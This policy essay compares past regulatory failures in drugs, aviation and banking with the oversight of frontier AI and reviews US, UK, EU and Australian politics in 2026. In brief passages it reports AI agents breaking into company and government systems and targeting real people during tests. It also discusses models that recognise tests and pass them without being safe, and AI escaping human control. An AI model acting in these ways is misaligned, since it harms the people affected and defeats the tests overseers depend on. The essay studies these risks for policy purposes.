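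There is a good case for delegation, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was in heavy use. The international team took no position on whether the system was desirable overall. The House committee thinks the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. One warning came in 2015, when the department's watchdog reported that FAA inspectors often found minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the MAX won approval, the FAA staff's unions objected to a plan to rely more on later audits, which they expected to miss unsafe features.

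After the crashes, Congress restricted delegation. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will respond. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back the final check of each new 737 MAX. In August 2023, some of its officials asked to return that job to Boeing, even though inspectors were finding more problems per inspection. Five months later, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

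The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the final check on some aircraft in alternate weeks, and over eight months they found problems at similar rates. The FAA (2026) therefore gave the whole job back to Boeing from 20 July. The comparison is a much better basis for trusting a company, though Boeing presumably knew that the FAA was making it. It also tested only whether finished aircraft match the approved design, not whether Boeing can be trusted to judge a new system like MCAS.

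The FAA, too, still has vacancies after a disaster. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026) told Congress in March that a third of the inspector posts in the office that oversees United Airlines were empty. To use fewer staff, the agency sometimes uses video for inspections that would normally have to be done in person.

### Banking: models that supervisors could not check

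Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that depositors don't bear the losses. Under Basel I, the international standard of 1988, a loan to almost any company needed capital worth 8 percent of the loan, however safe the company was. This gave banks a reason to prefer riskier loans that paid more interest. Basel II, agreed in 2004, tied capital to risk. A bank could estimate the risk with its own models if its supervisor approved them. *The Sub-prime Crisis* (2008), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, judged that the advanced version of Basel II "comes close to letting banks set their own" basic capital.

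A small difference in the estimated chance of default could change the capital a bank needed by millions of euros. On the formula's standard assumptions, a bank needed about €7.4 million of capital for a €100 million company loan if the borrower had a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and about €4 million if the chance was 0.25 percent.

A supervisor could hardly tell from a bank's results which of those two estimates was right. A bank with 400 such loans should expect four defaults a year if the true risk is 1 percent, and one if it is 0.25 percent. But even at the higher risk, and with defaults that are independent of each other, it would have at most one default in about 9 percent of years (0.99⁴⁰⁰ + 400 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹⁹ ≈ 0.09). Real defaults come in clusters, so a bank with a bad model could look fine for a whole boom, and much of the recent data before 2008 came from a boom.

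From 2007, German supervisors approved banks' risk models one loan portfolio at a time, holding back each approval until they felt comfortable with the model. This let Behn, Haselmann and Vig use the central bank's records to compare loans under approved models with loans whose models were still awaiting approval. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, banks reported lower risk on the loans under models the supervisors had approved, but those loans defaulted more often. The reported risk was lower even when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. Banks also charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, so they probably knew the real risk.

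Supervisors' capacity seems to have mattered. In a comparison across countries, Mariathasan found that reported risk fell most where the legal framework for supervision was weak, where banks were short of capital, and where supervisors oversaw many banks that used their own models. Countries with many such banks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Basel II's credit models cannot have caused much of the 2008 crisis, because most banks had only just adopted them and American banks had not. Banks had, however, used their own models for trading risks since the late 1990s. Britain's regulator approved Northern Rock's credit models in June 2007, which let the bank raise its dividend. By September, its depositors were queuing for their money. The bank failed because it could not borrow, and its loans were not the immediate problem. But the regulator's own review found high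 turnover in the team supervising the bank and poor records of important meetings. The supervisors had judged the models without watching the business closely enough.

GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* says the original idea was for supervisors to spot-check banks' models and otherwise leave banks alone. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed instead to limit how far the models could lower a bank's capital requirement. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, may not fall below 72.5 percent of the figure the standard method gives. Supervisors can enforce that floor without knowing whether a bank's models are any good.

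### Congress closes its technology office

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because it had been relying on executive branch experts to judge the executive branch's own plans. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the office as a small advisory body with no regulatory powers, under a board split evenly between the parties. Committee chairs could request studies, and the office hired contractors for subjects its staff did not know well. It produced about 750 publications, and its budget in 1995 was $21.3 million.

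The Office of Technology Assessment had 143 full-time staff and closed on 29 September 1995 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). A new Republican majority in Congress, intent on shrinking the government, had withdrawn its funding that year. Some of the complaints against the office were fair. Its studies often took too long for the legislative calendar, and critics thought other agencies could do the same work. Members of Congress also accused it of bias, though others found its reports balanced.

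Those other agencies were slow to take over. In 2002 Congress told its auditors, now the Government Accountability Office, to start assessing technologies, and by 2019 they had produced 16 assessments. That is fewer than one a year, while the old office put out more than 30 publications a year, although its total includes background papers and workshop proceedings. In 2019, after Congress had gone almost 25 years without a comparable body, the auditors set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

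Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The office's reports are still available, but Congress lost the ability to order new ones from people who already understood the subject. That loss is hard to see because, while planes may crash when an aircraft regulator fails, nobody can point to the particular law that good advice would have improved. This may help explain why the office was easy to close and has been hard to revive.

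### What a crisis can supply

The drug disasters won votes in Congress for laws that other people had mostly prepared, but they did not provide Kelsey's training. A crisis can also lead to new capacity, though. The 1938 law, passed within months of a disaster, gave the FDA applications to judge, and because the agency had to judge them, it built up a staff of expert reviewers over decades. At the FAA, the crashes brought tighter rules, but seven years later important posts were still empty.

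These histories may exaggerate how much crises change, because scholars seldom study the disasters that changed nothing. They still suggest that a government's response to an AI disaster would depend on what it had prepared beforehand. Britain's AISI could publish its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after the announcement because it had spent more than two years recruiting testers. Australia had no bill ready when it learned of the Medicare breach, and its new law is not due until 2027. A government that starts hiring after a serious incident could gain new powers long before it has staff who can use them.

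### When delegation empties a regulator

Aviation regulators delegated for decades without obvious harm, so delegation alone does not explain the 737 MAX failures. Delegation became more dangerous when the FAA stopped choosing and talking to the people who did the checking, and when it handed over new and unfamiliar systems as well as routine ones. By then its engineers could no longer learn about the aircraft from their own work. The German supervisors had a related problem, because they examined banks' models without a reliable estimate of their own to compare with the results.

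AI regulators are starting from a weaker position than the FAA's. Developers already do most of the safety testing, and no officials remember doing it themselves. The EU AI Office, with 38 people in its safety team, will mostly read what companies send. Drawing on the FAA's alternating weeks, a regulator could repeat a random sample of each developer's tests on the same model, without telling the company in advance which ones. If the results differed, the regulator could do more of the testing itself. Repeating the tests would also keep its own testers in practice.

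When a regulator cannot tell who is right, a minimum requirement like the Basel floor offers a different kind of protection. A government could require a minimum level of security for every frontier model, however safe its developer judges it to be. This rule would sometimes impose unnecessary security on a harmless model, but it would not depend on experts whom the government may fail to hire.

### Where the comparison fails

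Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and got approval in 2017. The plane was descended from one first certified in 1967, so an FAA engineer could spend a whole career learning about one family of planes. Kelsey's experience from 1937 was still useful in 1960. Frontier developers now release new models every few weeks, so an AI regulator has to keep retraining its experts as well as replacing those who leave.

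The FDA could also recruit from medical schools and universities, where many pharmacologists had never worked for a drug company. Far fewer people know how to test frontier models, and most universities cannot afford the computing power to train one. An AI regulator will therefore have more trouble finding competent staff who are independent of the industry.

Mistakes may also be harder to reverse with AI. FDA inspectors could collect bottles of the elixir, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, but no agency can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators also can't wait for enough disasters to learn whether developers' risk estimates are accurate. Banks had years of defaults to learn from, and their supervisors still approved bad risk models, but AI regulators have no such record for the catastrophes that worry them most.

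AI is easier to check than aircraft or drugs in one respect, because tests can be repeated quickly. A tester can run the same model thousands of times in simulation, change one condition, and run it again that afternoon. An FAA engineer cannot crash the same aircraft a thousand times to see how often a fault is fatal, and a drug trial may take years. Governments can also share tests, so one written in London can run in Canberra. A small office could therefore do far more checking per person than the FAA's 24 engineers assigned to Boeing, if it has the computing power and the company gives it the real model.

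## What makes political leaders build oversight of AI or let it decay?

Even a small testing office needs politicians to fund it every year, and their incentives mostly discourage them from doing so. AI oversight benefits the whole public, which rarely notices when an accident has been prevented, while most of the costs fall on a few companies that read proposed rules closely. Suppose a safety rule would spare Americans $5 billion in expected damage a year and cost five frontier developers $500 million in total. The rule is worth ten times what it costs, but each of 340 million Americans gains only about $15, while each developer loses $100 million. Most companies would hire lobbyists to prevent a loss that large, and few people would write to a senator to defend so small a gain.

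Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Laws that favour the large group do pass, usually when a determined politician takes them up or a scandal angers the public. Both happened with the American drug law of 1962. AI oversight has a further handicap, because a leader who hires testers pays for them now, but the accident they prevent might have happened under a successor.

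Rivalry with other countries also makes leaders more reluctant to build oversight. Trump withdrew the first draft of his testing order in May 2026 because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. Hopes of economic growth have a similar effect. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after November's midterm elections for Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that the victorious Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Safety testing did not cause the fall, but a leader who has just seen one like it may hesitate to do anything else that AI investors dislike.

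Governments also buy from the companies they oversee. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined ceiling of $800 million is 80 times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, although actual spending may be far lower. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to keep it available. This pressure is not decisive, since the same government took Anthropic's main models off the market for weeks in June 2026.

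### Popular, but rarely decisive

Most Americans say they want AI regulation. In spring 2025, 80 percent of adults told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed. In a Pew Research Center survey published the same year, 58 percent worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. But these answers don't show whether anyone would change their vote over AI regulation.

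The midterms were a better test of how much voters care. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) likewise concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Data centres were the exception, with voters going against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

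Anger about data centres will not necessarily produce better oversight of models. A town can visibly block a data centre without hiring anyone who can tell whether a model helps people make weapons. Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge in 2028 whether politicians did anything about AI, and they think new policies will have to affect how people feel in their daily lives. If so, electricity bills and jobs will probably get more attention than a testing institute whose best work voters don't see. The Democrats also won with many kinds of candidates and little agreement on AI.

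### What $79 million bought

AI companies have long lobbied Congress. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. But the larger sums in 2026 went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million in races for 68 House and Senate seats.

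The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that its backers also want to punish lawmakers who push for state rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

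The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

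This race does not fit Olson's theory very well. The side asking for more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, because one group of AI donors had a reason to fund it. That helps legislators who want oversight, but it leaves them dependent on people connected with Anthropic, a company they would oversee. Anthropic could support strict rules in general and still resist a rule that would delay its next model.

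Leading the Future did worse in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The network had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

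Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and reads this as a retreat from public hostility. The networks may also favour safe seats because backing a certain winner can buy goodwill and make the donor look powerful, even though it cannot change the result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that was the model for the AI ones, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of these groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The 2026 results should reduce that fear, although a state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act will still remember the $8.1 million.

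### How AI became a partisan issue

Early American AI laws often had support from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked at why, and at what changed. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

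- Politicians define the problem differently, for example as a threat to civil rights or as a race for economic leadership.
- They favour different tools. A task force offends almost nobody, but binding rules revive old arguments about the size of government.
- The people who speak for a policy may belong to one side. Academics could often appeal to both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives are more likely to provoke opposition.
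- An issue can become attached to an area where the parties already disagree, such as policing or consumer protection.

Supporters of the early laws could avoid some of these conflicts because AI did not yet belong to an established policy area. They could present a proposal as part of whichever area had the least conflict, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". This tactic became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it.

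The evidence is limited because fewer than 2 percent of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. All four debates ended in a law, so the cases probably overstate how well compromise worked. Still, the analysis helps explain the politics of 2026, when AI became linked to data centres, jobs and distrust of the rich, issues that do not split cleanly along party lines. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

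### Pre-emption after the 99 to 1 vote

The dispute over pre-empting state AI laws with federal law has also cut across party lines. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. After a compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

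Fewer senators opposed the idea than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. By November, Republicans were again seeking support for pre-emption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which cannot repeal state AI laws but told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funds.

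The next serious attempt to preempt state AI laws, a bipartisan draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, offered federal rules in return. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

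By December the bargain had disappeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, including a revised version of Trahan's, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In about 18 months the proposed ban on state laws had shrunk from ten years to five, then three, then nothing, at least in the leading bills.

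These bills still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter rules. Hashim's estimate from the day after the election supports this. He thought the Democrats might end up with 261 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so at least 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even without a veto. Those four would have little reason to vote for a strict bill the president would veto, but they might support one he would sign.

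### Do alarming events change policy?

Governments had plenty of warnings in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview came in April, and over the summer and autumn the public learned that AI agents had broken into companies' systems and an Australian government portal. The table separates what governments announced by early December from the money, staff and law that followed.

| | Announcements and orders | Money | Staff | Law |
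|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing order; request for a safety pact; Super Intelligence Force | Testing centre still at $10 million; agencies fund the order from existing budgets | Testing centre lost another director | No new federal law; three strong bills |
| Britain | AI security plans | Unclear | New AI Taskforce beside the prime minister | Changes planned; AISI still has no power to demand models |
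| Australia | Accepted all 18 recommendations of its review | Unclear | Dedicated regulator planned | Legislation due in 2027 |
| European Union | Joined 21 national leaders in calling for mandatory testing | New AI Office posts depend on the 2027 budget | 38 more posts planned | Enforcement powers began in August, under a law proposed in 2021 |

Trump signed his testing order about two months after the Mythos announcement, and the Commerce Department's export ban on Anthropic came the same month. Both could happen quickly because they needed only the executive branch, but that also makes them easy to undo, as Trump showed when he undid Biden's AI order. Europe's new powers are much harder to remove, but the events of 2026 did not create them.

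Congress was slower. In mid-September, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own tools, the House was about to recess until early November. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. No such law had passed by early December, eight months after Mythos. Congress took about as long to pass the 1938 drug law after the sulfanilamide deaths, but that bill was almost ready before the deaths.

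The events may have had more effect on what politicians were willing to propose. In June, the bipartisan House draft asked developers to disclose risks and restrained the states. By December, the most ambitious bill was Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. It is hard to say how much of the change came from misbehaving agents and how much from the election, but the election cannot explain all of it, because Guthrie supported a kill switch before the vote.

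The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This is the most specific demand so far, but it puts the work on the companies, and the government would still need people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Alarming events have so far changed what leaders say and order much more than what their governments can do. A 2027 budget with substantial funding for testing would be the best evidence that this has changed.

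### Persuading legislators one at a time

Some campaigners have tried to persuade politicians without waiting for an incident. ControlAI, a London group that warns of human extinction from AI, cold-emailed British MPs and members of the House of Lords to offer briefings. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises an interview in which Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described the early results. ControlAI got 60 meetings, and 20 of the people it met signed a statement on taking the extinction risk seriously. Alfour says this surprised people in AI safety, many of whom had presumably thought the subject too strange for politicians. He recommends describing the danger to legislators without softening it.

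One in three is impressive for a single meeting with a stranger, but it counts only those who agreed to meet, who were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. If ControlAI had written to all 1,450 or so members of both houses, 20 signatures would be 1.4 percent of them. The campaign kept growing, and in December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is roughly 7 percent of Parliament, which is more than a few eccentrics.

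Policy has followed much more slowly. Labour had already promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, so the campaign was asking the government to keep its word. Ministers announced plans for legislation only in October 2026, after a change of prime minister and a summer of incidents. A month later, AISI still had no legal right to test a model. ControlAI has good evidence that direct persuasion can win a legislator's signature. A backbencher risks very little by signing, though, while a minister who brings in a bill has to find time in Parliament, face the companies and perhaps annoy Washington. The signatures could become more useful when a bill arrives, because its supporters will already know whom to ask for votes.

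### Judges, presidents and expert bodies

Once politicians set up an expert body, the law affects how much its expertise counts. For 40 years, under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, American courts accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

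At the hearing in that case, Justice Elena Kagan cited AI as a subject on which Congress cannot foresee what a law will need to cover. She thought Congress would rather leave the gaps to experts than to judges. Supporters of the ruling reply that interpreting law is a judge's job, and that under *Chevron* the meaning of a statute could change whenever a new president took office. That possibility gives companies planning years ahead some reason to prefer a court's answer.

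*Loper Bright* creates the most trouble for agencies that apply old laws to AI. A developer could argue that the FTC's power over unfair business practices doesn't cover a particular kind of model testing, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading of the law. The ruling matters less for technical findings, because courts still generally respect an agency's judgment on facts, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Congress can also give a regulator explicit authority to define terms, so the regulator's decision about which models count as dangerous would be easier to defend in court under a new law that granted this authority than under an old law not written for AI.

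The Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* affects the experts' jobs more directly. Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump's stated reason was that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court upheld the dismissal on 29 June 2026, according to ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026). The six-to-three decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions.

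In the decision reported in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power, because only this makes them accountable to him and him accountable to the people. He said the FTC is in effect an executive body because it enforces about 80 statutes. Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong" and said it gave the president a licence to defy the laws he must carry out. The ruling leaves the Federal Reserve's independence in place for now.

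The FTC is now questioning Anthropic and OpenAI, and all its remaining commissioners are Republicans whom the president can dismiss. A company cannot easily tell whether it was subpoenaed because of evidence or because of a quarrel with the White House. According to NPR, the ruling on the president's power to dismiss commissioners also casts doubt on protections at other agencies, including the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. A government AI tester who was fired over an unwelcome result might have to appeal to that board.

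But independence from elected leaders also has drawbacks. Voters cannot remove an independent commissioner who grows too close to the industry, and leaders may ignore a body they do not control. AISI has no legal independence, and much of its influence comes from its closeness to prime ministers. Protection from dismissal also does not guarantee a budget, as the closure of Congress's own technology office showed.

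The three new bills would put their regulator inside the Commerce Department, where the president could probably have removed its head even before *Slaughter*. Congress could still protect the regulator's findings, for example by requiring it to send every test result to the intelligence committees within 30 days and to publish a version without the dangerous details. A president could dismiss an official for writing an unwelcome report, but the committees would notice if the report did not arrive.

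## Should governments build capacity before they write strict rules?

The EU wrote binding rules for AI and then looked for people to enforce them. Britain hired testers first and has yet to give them legal powers. *Radical Optionality*, an essay Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock published in April 2026, recommends a sequence close to Britain's, in which governments spend heavily on the ability to regulate AI but hold back strict rules until they prove necessary.

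### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock start from these assumptions:

1. There is a real chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and limit the dangers.
3. A technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
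4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

The dangers of advanced AI are so hard to foresee that detailed rules written today would probably address the wrong ones, and such rules are hard to change later. But institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to act without experts or good information. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start building capacity now and leave detailed rules until later. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, he asked readers to accept only "some possibility" of transformative AI within about 15 years.

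Most of the proposed measures would place little burden on companies. Developers would publish their safety policies, send more sensitive information to a federal office in confidence, and eventually let auditors check both. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. This protection matters because a company could probably have legally released a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without any warning. Congress would write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and give it more money and a wider mandate, and governments would subsidise independent testers such as METR.

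The government would also publish security standards for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and could require federal contractors to meet those standards. If a foreign power steals the weights, the government can no longer control who uses the model. Finally, agencies would hire more top experts than their current work requires, to have a reserve for emergencies.

### What a 5 percent chance is worth

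Many people support a bigger testing budget, but Winter and Bullock think there should be almost no limit on the money, work and political capital that governments put into preparing. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of wasting its whole budget, the other 5 percent would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

The expected benefit of a measure can be written as *p* × *d* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that the measure works, *d* is how much it then improves the odds of a good transition to transformative AI, and *V* is how much better a good transition is than a bad one. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of working, and *V* is $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's economic output.

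| Improvement in the odds if the measure works | Expected benefit | Return on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | $50 million | A loss of $950 million |
| 0.02 percentage points | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 percentage point | $50 billion | 50 times the cost |
| 20 percentage points | $1 trillion | 1,000 times the cost |

Small budgets pass this test easily. Raising the American testing centre's funding from $10 million to $100 million would pay for itself if the increase, when it worked, improved the odds by about one in 55,000. But a thousandfold return on $1 billion would require an improvement of 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one office. Winter and Bullock mention only "some positive impact", which is consistent with every row of the table.

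Counting the lives of future generations could make *V* thousands of times larger, and almost any spending would then look worthwhile, whether on AI, pandemic defences or preventing nuclear war. A finance minister would still need to compare them. If $1 billion for pandemic defences returned 20 times its cost, an AI measure that improved the odds by 1 percentage point would be the better choice, but one that improved them by 0.1 points would not.

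Building capacity takes people and political capital as well as money. Few people can test frontier models, and a government that hires one from a developer's safety team weakens that team. Political capital is limited too, however important the cause. And the first £66 million a year for an institute like AISI probably buys much more safety than the tenth £66 million would. The calculation is good evidence that present budgets are too small, but little evidence that they should be almost unlimited.

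It also assumes that a failed measure only wastes money. Let *q* be the chance that the measure makes the odds worse by as much as success would improve them. The expected benefit is then (*p* − *q*) × *d* × *V*. If *q* is 4 percent, the benefit falls by four fifths, and at 5 percent it falls to zero, however large *V* is. The risk is real, since AISI's cyber tests led agents to target real people in July 2026, and an office holding confidential reports on dangerous models would attract spies.

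Winter and Bullock make a similar point against supporters of strict precaution, who argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. They reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, so the stakes are huge on both sides. The same objection applies to their own argument for spending wherever capacity could do serious harm. They accept that governments should avoid counterproductive measures and chose their proposals accordingly, so their argument depends on whether they chose well.

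### Who has to prove what

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, favours what he calls permissionless innovation. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless opponents can show that the technologies will cause serious harm. Governments would enforce existing laws and help industries set voluntary standards. He argues that regulators cannot foresee how people will use a technology, and that nobody notices the inventions a rule has prevented.

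Winter and Bullock agree with much of this. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. They also think barriers to nuclear power have probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They think support for permissionless AI usually depends on an unstated forecast that AI will never become that dangerous.

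A libertarian could reply that governments restricted nuclear weapons once they knew what the bombs could do, and that nobody knows what future AI could do. The disagreement is then partly about how much warning governments will get. The warning seems short for hacking, since AISI found that open models reach the level of closed frontier models within four to seven months, and the EU often needs longer than that to hire one specialist.

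Supporters of licensing want to reverse the burden of proof. Much like a drug company, a developer would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, or even before building it. Some want a complete halt. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

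Their main reason is that some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. A well-prepared government can fine a company for a bad release, but a fine would be little use if the system had already escaped human control. The limits of safety tests make this worry more serious. A model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe, so a government that waits for a failed test may never see one.

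Winter and Bullock object that authoritarian states would continue the research, and that strict measures have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The second objection is weaker now than it was in April, because Adam Schiff has since proposed a form of licensing in his MONITOR Act and the leaders of 21 countries want mandatory testing. Licensing no longer looks remote, although a treaty to stop frontier development still does.

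Supporters of licensing and supporters of radical optionality agree that waiting for clear evidence means acting too late. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot see what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily. One response is to write rules early and accept that some will be wrong. Winter and Bullock would instead prepare early so that the government can act quickly once it knows more.

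But a government can be prepared and still not know when to act, as a reader of Bullock's July article pointed out. If leaders would respond in time to only one warning in four, capacity that depends on their response is worth a quarter of what it would be if they always did. Winter and Bullock mention a partial solution, the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a legislature could decide now that if a model completes AISI's 32-step attack in a set share of attempts, its developer must meet a strict security standard before releasing it. Leaders would then need political courage before the emergency, when lobbying might be weaker, and testers would know which results matter.

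Strict rules can also create capacity, as the 1938 drug law did at the FDA. Congress might never have paid for the agency's expert reviewers if they had no decisions to make. AISI has grown without any legal powers, but it has had unusual support from three prime ministers. A government whose leaders are less supportive might do better to pass a narrow rule early, partly so that its experts have decisions to make.

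### The narrow corridor

A state that can control AI companies might also misuse its power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The corridor lies between two kinds of state, which they name after Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan. The despotic Leviathan crushes its citizens' freedom, and the absent Leviathan is too weak to protect them.

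Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. By AGI they mean AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. (This is Justin Bullock, not the co-author of *Radical Optionality*.)

AI could make the state overbearing by making surveillance easy. Police mostly look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but a model could watch every camera all the time. Many laws are tolerable only because officials do not enforce them every time. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction. Tesla let test versions of its self-driving software do the same, but recalled the software in 2022 after talks with the American road safety regulator. Enforcing the law as consistently on people would feel draconian. A government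 that replaced officials with AI agents would also need fewer people to agree to an order, so control could pass to a handful of leaders.

AI could also make the state powerless. Criminals could use it to create false identities or financial structures too complex for investigators to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any regulator could track. Organisations that run mostly on AI could outperform government departments, and citizens might then see less reason to accept the state's authority.

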